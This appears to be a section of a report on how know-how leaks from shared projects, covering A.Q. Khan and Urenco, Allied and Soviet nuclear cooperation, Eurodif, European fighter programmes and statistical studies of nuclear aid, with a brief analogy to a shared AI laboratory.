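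Britain learned of the affair at about the same time as the public. It asked for a full report in April 1979, when the allegations were already in the press, and received one in October. Lamont told the House of Commons that December that the Dutch had not told the joint committee that Khan had left, and had reported the apparent breach only long after it happened. Asked why, he said that Britain had received "no satisfactory explanation". Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt. She told parliament that the Dutch report examined how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing, but that she could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

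The delay may have helped Pakistan buy what it needed. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had called the debate, argued that Britain might have stopped sales of inverters to Pakistan sooner if it had known about Khan. Inverters are electrical devices used in centrifuge plants and in many other industries. British firms could export them freely until November 1978, when the government began requiring licences for certain types. The Dutch had not yet told Britain anything, so it must have become suspicious for some other reason. An earlier warning could have brought the controls forward by three years at most.

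The Dutch working party found it plausible that Pakistan had gained centrifuge technology through Khan, but thought it unproven that he had deliberately taken secrets. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, officials also concluded that Pakistan had saved "considerable" time in setting up a pilot enrichment plant, but they did not estimate how many years.

An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence on 14 November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison over two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. An appeal court quashed the verdict because the summons had gone to an address Khan had left. Donner pointed out that the appeal had not affected the substance of the verdict. Prosecutors closed the case in 1986 because Pakistan would not hand Khan over. The case had not covered his conduct at FDO, so no court ever decided whether he took secrets home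 from Amsterdam.

Nobody can now re-examine the evidence, because the case file has disappeared. The state archive inspectors thought it had most likely been destroyed routinely under retention rules from 1937, but they could not rule out that somebody had borrowed it and never returned it.

Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in the mid-1970s and prime minister from 1982, later said the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could watch him. The *New York Times* had reported in December 2004 that the agency twice kept the Dutch from arresting him. In the 2006 debate, Donner said a transcript of Lubbers's interview showed he was only speculating. Remkes said the Dutch service knew of no such request. He confirmed it had been in touch with foreign services about Khan, but wouldn't say whether the CIA was one of them.

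Choosing between these accounts is difficult because Lubbers was speaking from memory after many years, while the ministers who contradicted him had not been in office at the time and were relying on incomplete records. Even if Lubbers was right, the request would explain only why Khan could later travel and buy so freely, not how he came to see secret designs at Almelo.

### How long Pakistan took

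*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports a television interview in which Khan gave his own dates for the programme. He said that Pakistan first enriched uranium with a centrifuge on 6 April 1978 and had reached 90 per cent enrichment, suitable for weapons, by early 1983. On 10 December 1984, he said, he wrote to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that a weapon was ready and could be exploded at a week's notice. Khan liked to take credit for the programme and had reason to make it look fast, so these dates are best treated as the earliest possible.

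By A. Q. Khan's account, Pakistan first enriched uranium two years and four months after he returned. Reaching weapon-grade uranium took almost five more years, about twice as long, although the programme by then had working centrifuges, experienced staff and a government that wanted results. This fits the view that drawings and supplier names are most useful at the start. A plant has to run large numbers of centrifuges together, which Union Carbide's analysts identified in 1960 as a major problem for any new programme.

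Pakistan also had to buy what its industry could not make. It obtained inverters and about 6,200 steel tubes, which according to *Part 1* were probably for its centrifuges, and Khan visited the factory that made the tubes. According to a cable in the National Security Archive's collection, a law student in Tilburg identified the supplier in the university newspaper and reported that it had delivered the tubes in 1976 without an export licence. The delivery came within about a year of Khan's return, so the purchasing must have started almost at once.

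Dutch investigators examined UCN's suppliers in 1979 and found one firm and one person who might have delivered sensitive goods to Pakistan. Prosecutors took both to court. One case ended in an acquittal in 1984 and the other in a conviction. Khan's friend and business partner Henk Slebos went on trading for decades. He said on Dutch television in 2005 that he had helped because he agreed in principle with Pakistan having the bomb. A court convicted him of an export offence that December.

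Other sales looked harmless. Philips delivered spare parts for cooling machines to a chemical company in Islamabad, and years later told a newspaper that it had believed the company was the real customer. The machines had so many peaceful uses, including storing semen for cattle breeding, that the factory shipped hundreds every year. A supplier can leak a capability unknowingly, even when it obeys every rule on secret information.

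### Iran, Libya, North Korea and Iraq

Pakistan then became a source of leaks itself. In February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. Pakistan put him under house arrest, which also kept American and IAEA investigators from questioning him. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes a network of experts, suppliers and front companies whose full extent nobody knows. The dates are also uncertain, since the National Security Archive puts Khan's transfers in the 1990s.

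An IAEA report of February 2004 treated Libya's centrifuge as an old German type. A senior official involved in the investigations of both Iran and Libya told *Nuclear Fuel* that this was a mistake and that the design's "finger prints" were Dutch. If the official was right, a design from a contractor's office in Amsterdam had reached Iran and Libya through Pakistan, although neither country had ever had anyone at Almelo.

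Iran and Libya got much more than Khan had carried home in 1975, because Pakistan had since found suppliers, solved the early problems and built machines that it could sell. Iran kept its programme largely secret until 2002 and had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. Libya had the same kind of help but never built a working plant. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the centrifuge historian R. Scott Kemp gives Libya as his clearest case of a state held back by its own politics, bureaucracy and culture. Libya had enough money, but it lacked the absorptive capacity to run a research programme, and suppliers could not sell it that capacity.

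Iraq also obtained Urenco technology through a contractor. In the late 1980s, German engineers who had worked for MAN, a supplier to Urenco's German partner, sold Iraq centrifuge documents and advised its staff. A German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999. Iraq had reached the stage of testing individual machines when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. Kemp lists Iraq, after Libya, as a possible second case of a country whose own institutions held it back. This is hard to judge because the war stopped Iraq after only a few years, and Pakistan was not making weapon-grade uranium after a few years either.

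### What the leak was worth

In the Dutch parliament in 2006, Karimi said that Pakistan had the bomb thanks to Khan's spying. Brinkhorst called the affair very unfortunate, but answered that knowledge and goods had also come from many other countries. Neither had to say what Pakistan would have done if Khan had never worked at FDO, but the value of the leak depends on that.

Kemp has done the most to answer this for centrifuges in general. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues from the history of twenty countries that almost no state needs foreign help or export-controlled parts to build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. By his account, the technical barrier was once real but weakened during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools improved,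 and the remaining difficulty is managing a research programme.

Published summaries of his article give different totals for the countries that needed little help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". These totals use different tests and need not conflict, since a country can manage with few people and simple tools and still have had foreign advice. On either count, around two thirds of the countries did without much of what Khan brought back to Pakistan.

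Jenkins notes, however, that the information needed to build a centrifuge has long been public, so a country could count as having had no outside help even if its engineers started from Zippe's published reports. Kemp's evidence suggests that countries could build centrifuges without foreign experts or parts, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so without knowledge from others.

Kemp's countries also included Sweden and Italy, whose industry was far ahead of Pakistan's. American officials had recognised much earlier that industrial capacity would matter. In February 1960, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. That month, Union Carbide estimated how long countries at three levels of industry would take to produce weapon-grade uranium, or a weapon, with centrifuges. A highly industrial country such as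 Sweden would need about five years, and a middling one such as Brazil six and a half. A country with little industry could do it in eight, but only with help from an advanced country. In its 1964 study, the company listed Pakistan, Egypt and Peru as examples of the least industrial group.

For that group, the 1964 study estimated about nine years with foreign help. Pakistan had some foreign help, and Khan wrote to General Zia nine years after his return. The match is partly luck, because the estimate was for producing enough uranium for one weapon, not for building the weapon, and engineers in 1964 could not have known what machine tools would be like in 1980. The best guide to staffing from those years is Union Carbide's own team of fifteen, but that team had a large American company behind it, and Pakistan would have needed many more people to do the same work.

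By the American estimates, a leak would unexpectedly help the weakest countries most. Stronger countries would only save time, but the weakest could not build a plant without both the knowledge and foreign equipment. This holds only for a weak country that can also organise the work and pay for what it can't make. Pakistan could do both, while Libya could pay but could not organise the work.

How much Pakistan gained therefore depends on whether it belonged in the weakest group by the late 1970s. If it did, Khan's years in Amsterdam may have been decisive. But if Kemp is right that the barrier was already falling, Pakistan would probably have mastered enrichment anyway, some years later. This seems more likely, because Pakistan solved the longer and harder part of the problem largely through its own work and purchases. A delay would still have mattered. Kemp accepts, in Jenkins's summary,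 that controls force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time on faults others have already fixed, and can keep it from building high-performance machines.

The supplier names may have been more useful to Pakistan than the designs. Zippe's design was already public, but nobody had published a list of firms that could make the parts. Pakistan also used the supplier names sooner than anything else Khan knew. Brinkhorst told parliament that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control than goods, and the Dutch and British governments eventually concentrated on controlling goods.

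### A contractor outside the committee's view

During the British debates of 1979, the Conservative MP Ray Whitney pointed out that Khan had never been employed by Urenco (Hansard, 1979). He blamed the Dutch authorities and thought none of the blame should fall on a successful three-nation project. He had a point legally, because the three governments had agreed common security rules but left each country to apply them. The joint committee never received Khan's name, so it could not refuse him.

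National Security Archive documents show that Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had an understanding on centrifuge secrecy from 1960. This is hard to reconcile with Brinkhorst's 2006 statement that the technology had not been secret until the early 1970s and that people had not seen it as a proliferation risk. The Dutch and Urenco both had secrecy rules, but these broke down between Urenco and a subcontractor that needed a translator.

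All three Urenco members bore the consequences of the leak. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. West Germany lost some of its secrets through a contractor working for its Dutch partner, and they went to Pakistan, which was not part of the consortium and had made no commitments to it.

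## Members of shared projects that later built their own

Pakistan never belonged to Urenco, so Khan had to take what information he could from a contractor's office. Several members of shared projects later built the same technology under their own control, while others stayed members for decades and built nothing separate. Comparing them requires knowing who learned what, what the partners withheld, what ended the sharing, and how long the national programme then took.

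The best-known cases are nuclear, and they fit the term "consortium" only loosely. The wartime bomb project was an American programme with British and Canadian partners, and most Soviet help to China was aid from one state to another. But in both cases, people learned part of a technology in a joint effort and continued developing it at home.

### Britain after Los Alamos

In 1941 Britain had the world's first project to design an atomic bomb, and its results helped persuade the Americans to start their own. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 brought the two projects together. British physicists went to Los Alamos to work on the bomb, and an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal worked on reactors.

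The Americans kept the British out of Hanford, the site where they produced plutonium. Britain later chose plutonium for its first bomb and had to design its own production reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. The first began running in October 1950, and the plutonium for the test was ready only in 1952. The exclusion from Hanford was therefore one reason the British programme took as long as it did.

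Congress ended the sharing with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Most legislators who voted for it had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, which was secret. A spy case also helped to end the sharing by hardening opinion in Washington. In March 1946 British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist from the Montreal laboratory who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The Act left Britain to build its own bomb without American help.

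On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to make an atomic bomb. They feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power, and they resented the American withdrawal from the wartime agreement. Only the resentment resulted from the American cut-off of nuclear cooperation. Ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, more than seven months before Truman signed the McMahon Act. Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, six years and two months after he signed it.

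The shared project also gave Britain people with the experience to run a large programme. William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, had worked at Los Alamos. John Cockcroft had directed the Montreal laboratory before he took charge of Harwell, the new British research establishment.

The United States agreed in 1958 to share weapons information with Britain again, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs. Britain then carried out 24 nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991. A national programme can help a country rejoin a shared one on better terms. "Breakout" is a slightly misleading word for what Britain did, because many of its leaders had wanted to restore the partnership all along.

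### Three countries and one laboratory in Montreal

Britain first asked the United States to host the team, and the laboratory went to Montreal only because the Americans refused for fear of espionage, according to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (2021). Hans Halban, a physicist who had fled Paris in 1940 with cans of heavy water, arrived in Montreal in November 1942 to set it up. Other scientists from France joined him, including Lew Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Jules Guéron and Pierre Auger.

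France had no share in running the project, but French scientists worked on it as individuals while Germany occupied their country. The French case therefore falls somewhere between a leak to a member and a leak to an outsider.

Goldschmidt and his colleagues learned about reactors and plutonium chemistry but not about bomb design. The Americans sent the laboratory irradiated uranium without explaining how they extracted plutonium from it, so the group worked out a method themselves. This took longer than following instructions, but it left them with a process they understood thoroughly.

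Several members of the French group helped start France's atomic energy commission, founded in October 1945. Kowarski had supervised the building of ZEEP, a small heavy-water reactor that began running in Canada in September 1945. He then managed the construction of Zoé, another small heavy-water reactor, near Paris. Design work started in 1947, and Zoé first ran on 15 December 1948. In November 1949 Goldschmidt's team extracted the first few milligrams of French plutonium from Zoé's fuel.

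The bomb took much longer. The commission's first scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist who opposed nuclear weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. The government took its first serious steps towards a bomb only at the end of 1954, and France tested one in February 1960. That was more than fourteen years after the commission was founded, though most of those years passed before any government had firmly decided that it wanted a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted from 1955 and got five years, which makes France look quick for a country without veterans of a bomb laboratory, but by then it had been working on plutonium for years with people from Montreal.

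France would very probably have built a reactor without Montreal. The Paris group was among the best in the world in 1939, and Joliot-Curie had stayed in France. Montreal gave France a project manager who had just built a similar machine, which may well have saved a few years.

Canada hosted the laboratory and learned as much about reactors as anyone in it. In December 1945 its government told parliament that it had no intention of making atomic bombs, and Canada never made any, but it did build a civil nuclear industry. University Affairs reports that about thirty Canadian-designed CANDU reactors are still operating, and that in 2009 the Chalk River site supplied at least 40 per cent of the world's radioactive isotopes for medical imaging. The historian Yves Gingras told the magazine that Canada was not "destined" for a major role in the industry and gained it through the accidents of war.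 If Gingras is right, Canada is the clearest case of a shared project creating a national industry that would not otherwise have existed.

Three countries drew on the same laboratory, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 denied all three access to American nuclear secrets. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, but Canada never tested one. Training explains little of this difference. Britain also had people who had worked at Los Alamos, but France had none and still built a bomb. Canada had American protection and did not want to become a nuclear power.

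### China and the Soviet Union

Besides receiving aid, China belonged to a consortium, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which eleven communist states founded in 1956 at Dubna, north of Moscow. The institute did basic physics and did not teach bomb-building, but it gave Chinese physicists access to large machines and strong colleagues. Wang Ganchang, one of its deputy directors, and the theorist Zhou Guangzhao both joined the Chinese bomb programme soon after returning home.

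The practical help came through agreements between Moscow and Beijing. Drawing on newly opened Chinese archives, Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered it because he needed Mao Zedong's support in the struggle for power after Stalin's death. From 1954 the help was for peaceful purposes and included a research reactor, a cyclotron, uranium prospecting and training for scientists and technicians. In 1957 Mao backed Khrushchev against rivals who had tried to remove him. In return, Khrushchev helped China with uranium enrichment, plutonium, warheads and missiles, and promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb.

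In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to doubt that Mao could be trusted with nuclear weapons. China also failed to hand over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. Khrushchev withdrew the promise of a model bomb in June 1959, and the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. Many projects fell behind schedule because equipment had not arrived or designs were unfinished. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. They tested the bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the advisers left.

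The aid China received before the break influenced the kind of bomb it built. Much of the Soviet equipment for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou had arrived by then, but work on a plutonium reactor had hardly begun. The first Chinese bomb therefore used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. The four earlier nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first tests.

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had saved China at least fifteen years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this and argues that foreign aid held China back in the longer term. The argument has some merit. In 1960 Chinese theorists kept repeating a long calculation because their result disagreed with a Soviet adviser's figure, until Zhou showed that the Soviet figure could not be right. But China would probably not have been better off without the Lanzhou equipment. The Soviet claim is no more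 convincing, since it implies that China could not have tested a bomb before 1979 without Soviet help. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Soviet officials wanted credit, and Chinese histories, as Shen and Xia note, concentrate on what China did alone after 1959.

They take the middle view that Soviet help gave China a broad nuclear industry, and that its withdrawal was a serious setback but came too late to stop the programme. They add that the break may even have strengthened Mao's determination.

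Mao, however, had wanted a bomb from the outset and meant to build on the peaceful aid to get one. The Communist Party began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad after 1946, especially those who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. In 1949, before the Soviet Union had shared anything, Mao's deputy Liu Shaoqi asked to tour Soviet nuclear sites, and Stalin showed him a film instead. China also had expertise from elsewhere. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Qian Sanqiang, often called the father of the Chinese bomb, spent over a decade in Paris with Joliot-Curie and his wife Irène before returning in 1948. A historian who counted only the people who had been to Dubna would therefore credit the Soviet Union with some knowledge that Chinese scientists had gained in Paris.

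### Urenco's members and Iran's share in Eurodif

West Germany and the Netherlands did the opposite of Britain and China. Both had centrifuge programmes before they joined Urenco, but neither has since built a separate enrichment industry or a weapon. Both had the ability to do so, with experienced engineers and a working plant on their own soil, at Almelo in the Netherlands and, from 1985, at Gronau in Germany.

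While a member of Urenco, West Germany kept working on enrichment outside the consortium. Its researchers at Karlsruhe developed a method that forces uranium gas through tiny curved nozzles, and in 1975 the government agreed to supply it to Brazil. The process used too much electricity to compete with centrifuges and never became an industry. West Germany already had access to a good centrifuge through Urenco, so it had little reason to spend more on the nozzle process.

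Urenco alone does not explain the absence of weapons. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make them on its territory. Both countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought inspections, and both relied on the United States for their defence. Rules against parallel programmes may also have helped. The case does show that a country can train centrifuge engineers in a shared project for half a century without using them for a programme of its own. It does not show how the partners would have reacted to a cut-off, because they never stopped sharing in that time.

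In 1973 France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed Eurodif to build an enrichment plant at Tricastin, in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent. Iran lent $1 billion towards the construction and in return could buy a tenth of the output.

Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it no enrichment technology. France designed and ran the plant, and its partners supplied money and expected fuel in return. Iran's later enrichment programme is consistent with this. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Iran instead used centrifuges based on designs from A. Q. Khan's network. If Eurodif had taught Iranian engineers anything important, what they built would probably show some trace of diffusion.

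Iran did not get the fuel either. After the revolution of 1979, the new government stopped its payments and cancelled much of the nuclear programme. When it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused, and the two countries did not settle their dispute over the loan until 1991. Iranian officials have often cited the affair as proof that they cannot rely on foreign enrichment. The argument is convenient for them, and Iran had other reasons to want its own plant, including a war with Iraq. Although the consortium passed on no know-how, it gave Iran a grievance that it could use to justify a national programme.

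The two enrichment consortia suggest two ways to set up a shared AI laboratory. Members could send staff to train the model, as Urenco's members did with centrifuges, or they could pay for it and receive only the right to use it. The second arrangement leaks much less capability, but it makes members dependent on whoever runs the laboratory, and a member that loses access loses what it paid for.

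### France's fighter aircraft

Know-how explains even less about the European fighter project of the 1980s. France left in 1985 to build the Rafale, while Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain went on to build the Eurofighter. O'Sullivan (2026), in *New French fighters, Germany out of the picture*, says they split because the French defence industry has always wanted to lead and own such projects. The French also wanted a lighter aircraft that could fly from a carrier.

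France already knew how to build fighters before the joint project. Its manufacturer, Dassault, had been making them for decades, and the government had ordered a demonstrator for the Rafale in 1983. The demonstrator flew in July 1986, less than a year after France left the project, which was too soon for work to have begun only after the exit. The finished aircraft entered naval service in 2001, two years before the Eurofighter reached its first customers. Someone looking only at the dates could easily mistake this for leakage, because they show a member leaving a consortium and soon flying its own aircraft.

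France has done much the same again. In 2017 it launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) with Germany, and Spain joined later. On 8 June 2026 the French and German governments abandoned the joint fighter at its centre because Dassault and Airbus could not agree on how to build it. A German official said other parts of FCAS would continue, including the network that links aircraft and drones (Space War, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026).

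In October the head of the French air force, Jérôme Bellanger, told parliament that the next fighter would be a national programme. It should fly conventional missions in 2040 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*). The defence ministry plans to begin the prototype phase in 2027 and full development in 2029 (Lausson, 2026, *Successeur du Rafale*). France remains open to foreign partners but no longer wants the aircraft to depend on them.

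French officials expect to keep much of what the joint project produced. Bellanger said the years spent on it "haven't been wasted", since teams had made progress on stealth, drones and the aircraft itself and could now continue that work nationally. Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reports that the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament almost all of the 2.5 billion invested over eight years would still be useful. This is a clear case of capability leaking from a shared project to a member's national programme, though nobody has suggested that it is improper.

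How much the joint project taught its members is uncertain. A minister who has just lost a project has good reason to say the money was well spent. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, has maintained that Dassault and its French partners already have all the skills they need and could build the aircraft for well below €50 billion. The truer this is, the less the joint project can have taught them. ntv's *An Dassault beißt sich nicht nur Merz die Zähne aus* (2026) describes Dassault as tiny beside Airbus and almost entirely dependent on the French state, yet used to building France's fighters alone.

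Germany belonged to the same project until it collapsed, but has not chosen to build a fighter alone. Two days after the collapse, Airbus announced an alliance with seven other firms, most of them German, and its defence chief said they had the expertise to build a fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. But in dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026), a report of 7 November, the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that German industry could not manage such a project alone and that he expected a decision by the end of March 2027. Germany may join the fighter programme run by Britain, Italy and Japan, although Pistorius worries that this could delay that programme. Alternatively, Airbus may develop another fighter with European partners. hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reports that Volker Mayer-Lay, who covers the air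 force for the governing Christian Democrats in parliament, favours working with Sweden, Spain and perhaps Canada.

The collapse of the shared project led the country that already had a complete fighter industry to start a national programme, while the country without one is looking for another shared project. It is too early to say whether either aircraft will fly.

### Whether the cut-off was the cause

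| Country and shared project | Who learned | What partners kept back | What ended the sharing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, wartime bomb project | Bomb designers and reactor staff | Plutonium production | American law, 1946 | Bomb test in 1952, after 6 years |
| France, Montreal laboratory | A few physicists and chemists | Bomb design, plutonium extraction | Staff returned home by 1946 | Reactor in 1948, bomb test in 1960, after about 14 years |
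| Canada, Montreal laboratory | Reactor physicists and engineers | Bomb design, plutonium extraction | American law, 1946 | Civil reactors, no bomb |
| China, Soviet aid and Dubna | Physicists, engineers and technicians | The model bomb | Soviet withdrawal, 1959–60 | Bomb test in 1964, after 4 years |
| West Germany and the Netherlands, Urenco | Centrifuge engineers | Little | Sharing continues | No separate industry or weapon |
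| Iran, Eurodif | No known trainees | All enrichment technology | Revolution of 1979 and later dispute | Centrifuges from another source |
| France, European fighter | Few, since Dassault had the skills | Unclear | French exit, 1985 | Rafale in service in 2001, after 16 years |
| France, FCAS | Design teams at several firms | Some company technology | Collapse, 2026 | National fighter planned for 2040 |
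| Germany, FCAS | Design teams at several firms | Some company technology | Collapse, 2026 | Decision due by March 2027 |

At first sight the pattern is strong. When sharing ended, a national programme usually followed or was already under way, as one would expect. No national programme followed in Urenco, where sharing continued.

The nine rows overstate the evidence, however, because three come from a single wartime project and two from FCAS, which leaves six separate episodes. Three rows concern France, which has insisted on independence in defence under almost every government since 1958. If French policy had been different, half of the apparent national breakouts would disappear.

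Historians have also written far more about countries that built bombs than about those that joined shared projects and did not. Dubna's membership records partly correct for this, because its founding members are known. Of the ten besides the Soviet Union, only China and, in 2006, North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon. Most of the others remained Soviet allies with little freedom to try. But being cut off by a partner is clearly not enough by itself to make a country build a bomb. Albania, which broke with Moscow in 1961, at about the same time as China, had neither the industry nor the money to build one. Canada, which had both, also lost access to American secrets and chose not to build one.

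A harder objection to answer is that these states wanted the technology before they joined. Britain had its own bomb project in 1941, Mao's government was looking for nuclear scientists before it received any Soviet help, and France ordered its fighter demonstrator two years before leaving the European project. All three wanted the technology first and may have joined because sharing was the fastest way to get it. They would probably have tried to build it anyway.

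Sometimes the wish for a national programme also helped cause the cut-off. Khrushchev stopped helping China partly because he feared what Mao would do with the bomb, and the fighter projects broke down largely because Dassault would not give up control. In such cases the break resulted partly from a member's ambition, which the consortium would still have had to deal with if it had avoided the break.

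Cutting off a member can also encourage it to build alone. Losing access was one of the reasons British ministers gave for doing so, and the Soviet withdrawal may have strengthened Mao's resolve even as it slowed his engineers. A partner that stops sharing early can still withhold a good deal. China never received the model bomb, and Britain had to learn to make plutonium for itself. But by the time the Americans and the Soviets cut off access, each had spent about three years or more training people who would keep what they had learned, and had given up most of its influence over what those people did next.

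## Statistical studies of aid between states and of employees who change firms

Unlike histories of successful programmes, statistical studies can help show how often shared know-how goes unused, because they count every country or firm in a period, including those that received help and did nothing with it. Political scientists have used them to test whether nuclear aid makes a country more likely to build weapons, and economists to measure what happens when employees take their skills to another firm.

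### Help with the hardest parts of a bomb

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He looked at sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium. The definition excludes scientific exchanges and ordinary reactors. He required at least two sources for each case and counted twelve countries that received such help.

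Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in any one year. The model controls for other influences, such as wealth, industry, a long-running rivalry with another state, and an alliance with a nuclear power. Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the yearly risk by 711 per cent, to about eight times its level without such assistance.

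Suppose a country without help has a 1 in 200 chance of acquiring a bomb in any year. Its chance over ten years is about 5 per cent. If help multiplies the yearly chance by eight, the ten-year chance rises to about 33 per cent. Even with this very large effect, most countries that receive help would still have no bomb after a decade.

The estimate is also very uncertain. Kroenig ran the analysis in several ways, and his standard errors imply the following 95 per cent ranges.

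| Countries compared | Number of countries | Yearly risk with help, as a multiple of the risk without it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Those with a weapons programme | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients and similar non-recipients | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The ten-year chance in the example would be 11 per cent at the bottom of the first range and 76 per cent at the top. The ranges are wide because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports that his result remains statistically significant if he leaves out any one of the three, but not if he leaves out any two.

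North Korea, another recipient, tested a weapon in 2006, after his data end. The test is not clearly a fourth case in his favour, because the bomb used plutonium and A. Q. Khan's network had supplied centrifuges for enriching uranium.

Kroenig counts help that a state gave, not secrets that someone took, so he lists France and China as Pakistan's suppliers and leaves out Urenco. Britain is not among his recipients, so its bomb counts as built without sensitive assistance, although many of its designers had worked at Los Alamos. West Germany and the Netherlands, which shared centrifuges through Urenco, are not listed either. His estimate therefore describes one government equipping another and excludes nearly everything that a consortium would do.

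### States that want weapons also look for help

A government that has decided to build a bomb will look for foreign help and is also more likely to end up with a bomb. Because of this selection effect, receiving help and getting a bomb will be correlated in the data even if the help contributes nothing.

Comparing all aided countries with all unaided ones can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten of 100 countries want a bomb, and that five of those ten will succeed whether or not anyone helps them. Eight of the ten receive foreign aid, as do twelve of the ninety that do not want a bomb. If the successes are spread evenly among the ten, four of the twenty aided countries get a bomb, compared with one of the eighty unaided countries. Aid appears to make success sixteen times as likely, although it has no effect. Comparing only the ten countries that want a bomb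 corrects the error, because half of the aided ones succeed and so do half of the unaided ones.

Kroenig made roughly that comparison when he looked only at the 18 countries that had a weapons programme. The estimated effect fell from about eight times the risk to about four times. This suggests that some of the original figure reflected the recipients' desire for weapons, although with so few cases the drop could also be chance. The 18 countries also differed in how much they wanted weapons. A government that will offend its allies to get a reprocessing plant is probably more determined than one that gives up after the first refusal.

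Kroenig also tried matching, which pairs each country that received help with a similar one that did not. Before matching, about 75 per cent of the observations of recipients were above his threshold for industrial capacity, compared with 23 per cent for non-recipients, and the two percentages for rivalry were close to these. Matching made the groups similar on both measures, and the estimated risk for recipients rose to nearly thirteen times that for non-recipients. He concluded that ignoring selection had, if anything, led him to understate the effect. But matching can balance only measured factors, and he had no measure of how much each government wanted a bomb.

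Suppliers are selective as well. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position best explains who gives sensitive assistance. States tend to help those that share an enemy with them. An enemy is also a good reason to want a bomb, so the same rivalry can lead to both the aid and the weapon. *Importing the Bomb* controls for rivalry, but it records only whether a country has at least one lasting rival, so it treats a dormant border dispute the same as a threat to the country's existence.

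Donors may even use aid to find out how capable a country is. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which assistance speeds up a weapons programme but also reveals the recipient's skill, which helps the donor judge what else to offer in return for restraint. If governments behave this way, they will sometimes knowingly help countries that are close to a bomb, and statistical estimates of the aid's effect will include some of what those countries already knew.

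### Reactors, training and technical aid

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they faced a threat to their security. This held even for help that most people would consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

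This is closer to what a shared laboratory does, since a large part of its work is training. The finding about threats also fits the distinction between having the skills for a national programme and wanting one. A country with trained people and no enemy has less use for a bomb, but those people may be very useful if an enemy appears ten years later.

Fuhrmann studied the selection of partners separately, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), and found that strategic reasons explained the agreements much better than norms against spreading weapons did. This complicates the main result because, if governments sign agreements for strategic reasons, the countries that receive many of them differ from the rest in ways that also affect whether they want weapons.

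*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined technical cooperation from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which many countries fund jointly and which helps its members with projects ranging from cancer treatment to uranium processing. The paper found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it after use. The agency has no enemies of its own, so the supplier's strategic motives should distort this result less than those of the other studies. But members propose the projects themselves, and a government already interested in weapons has good reason to request help with the fuel cycle.

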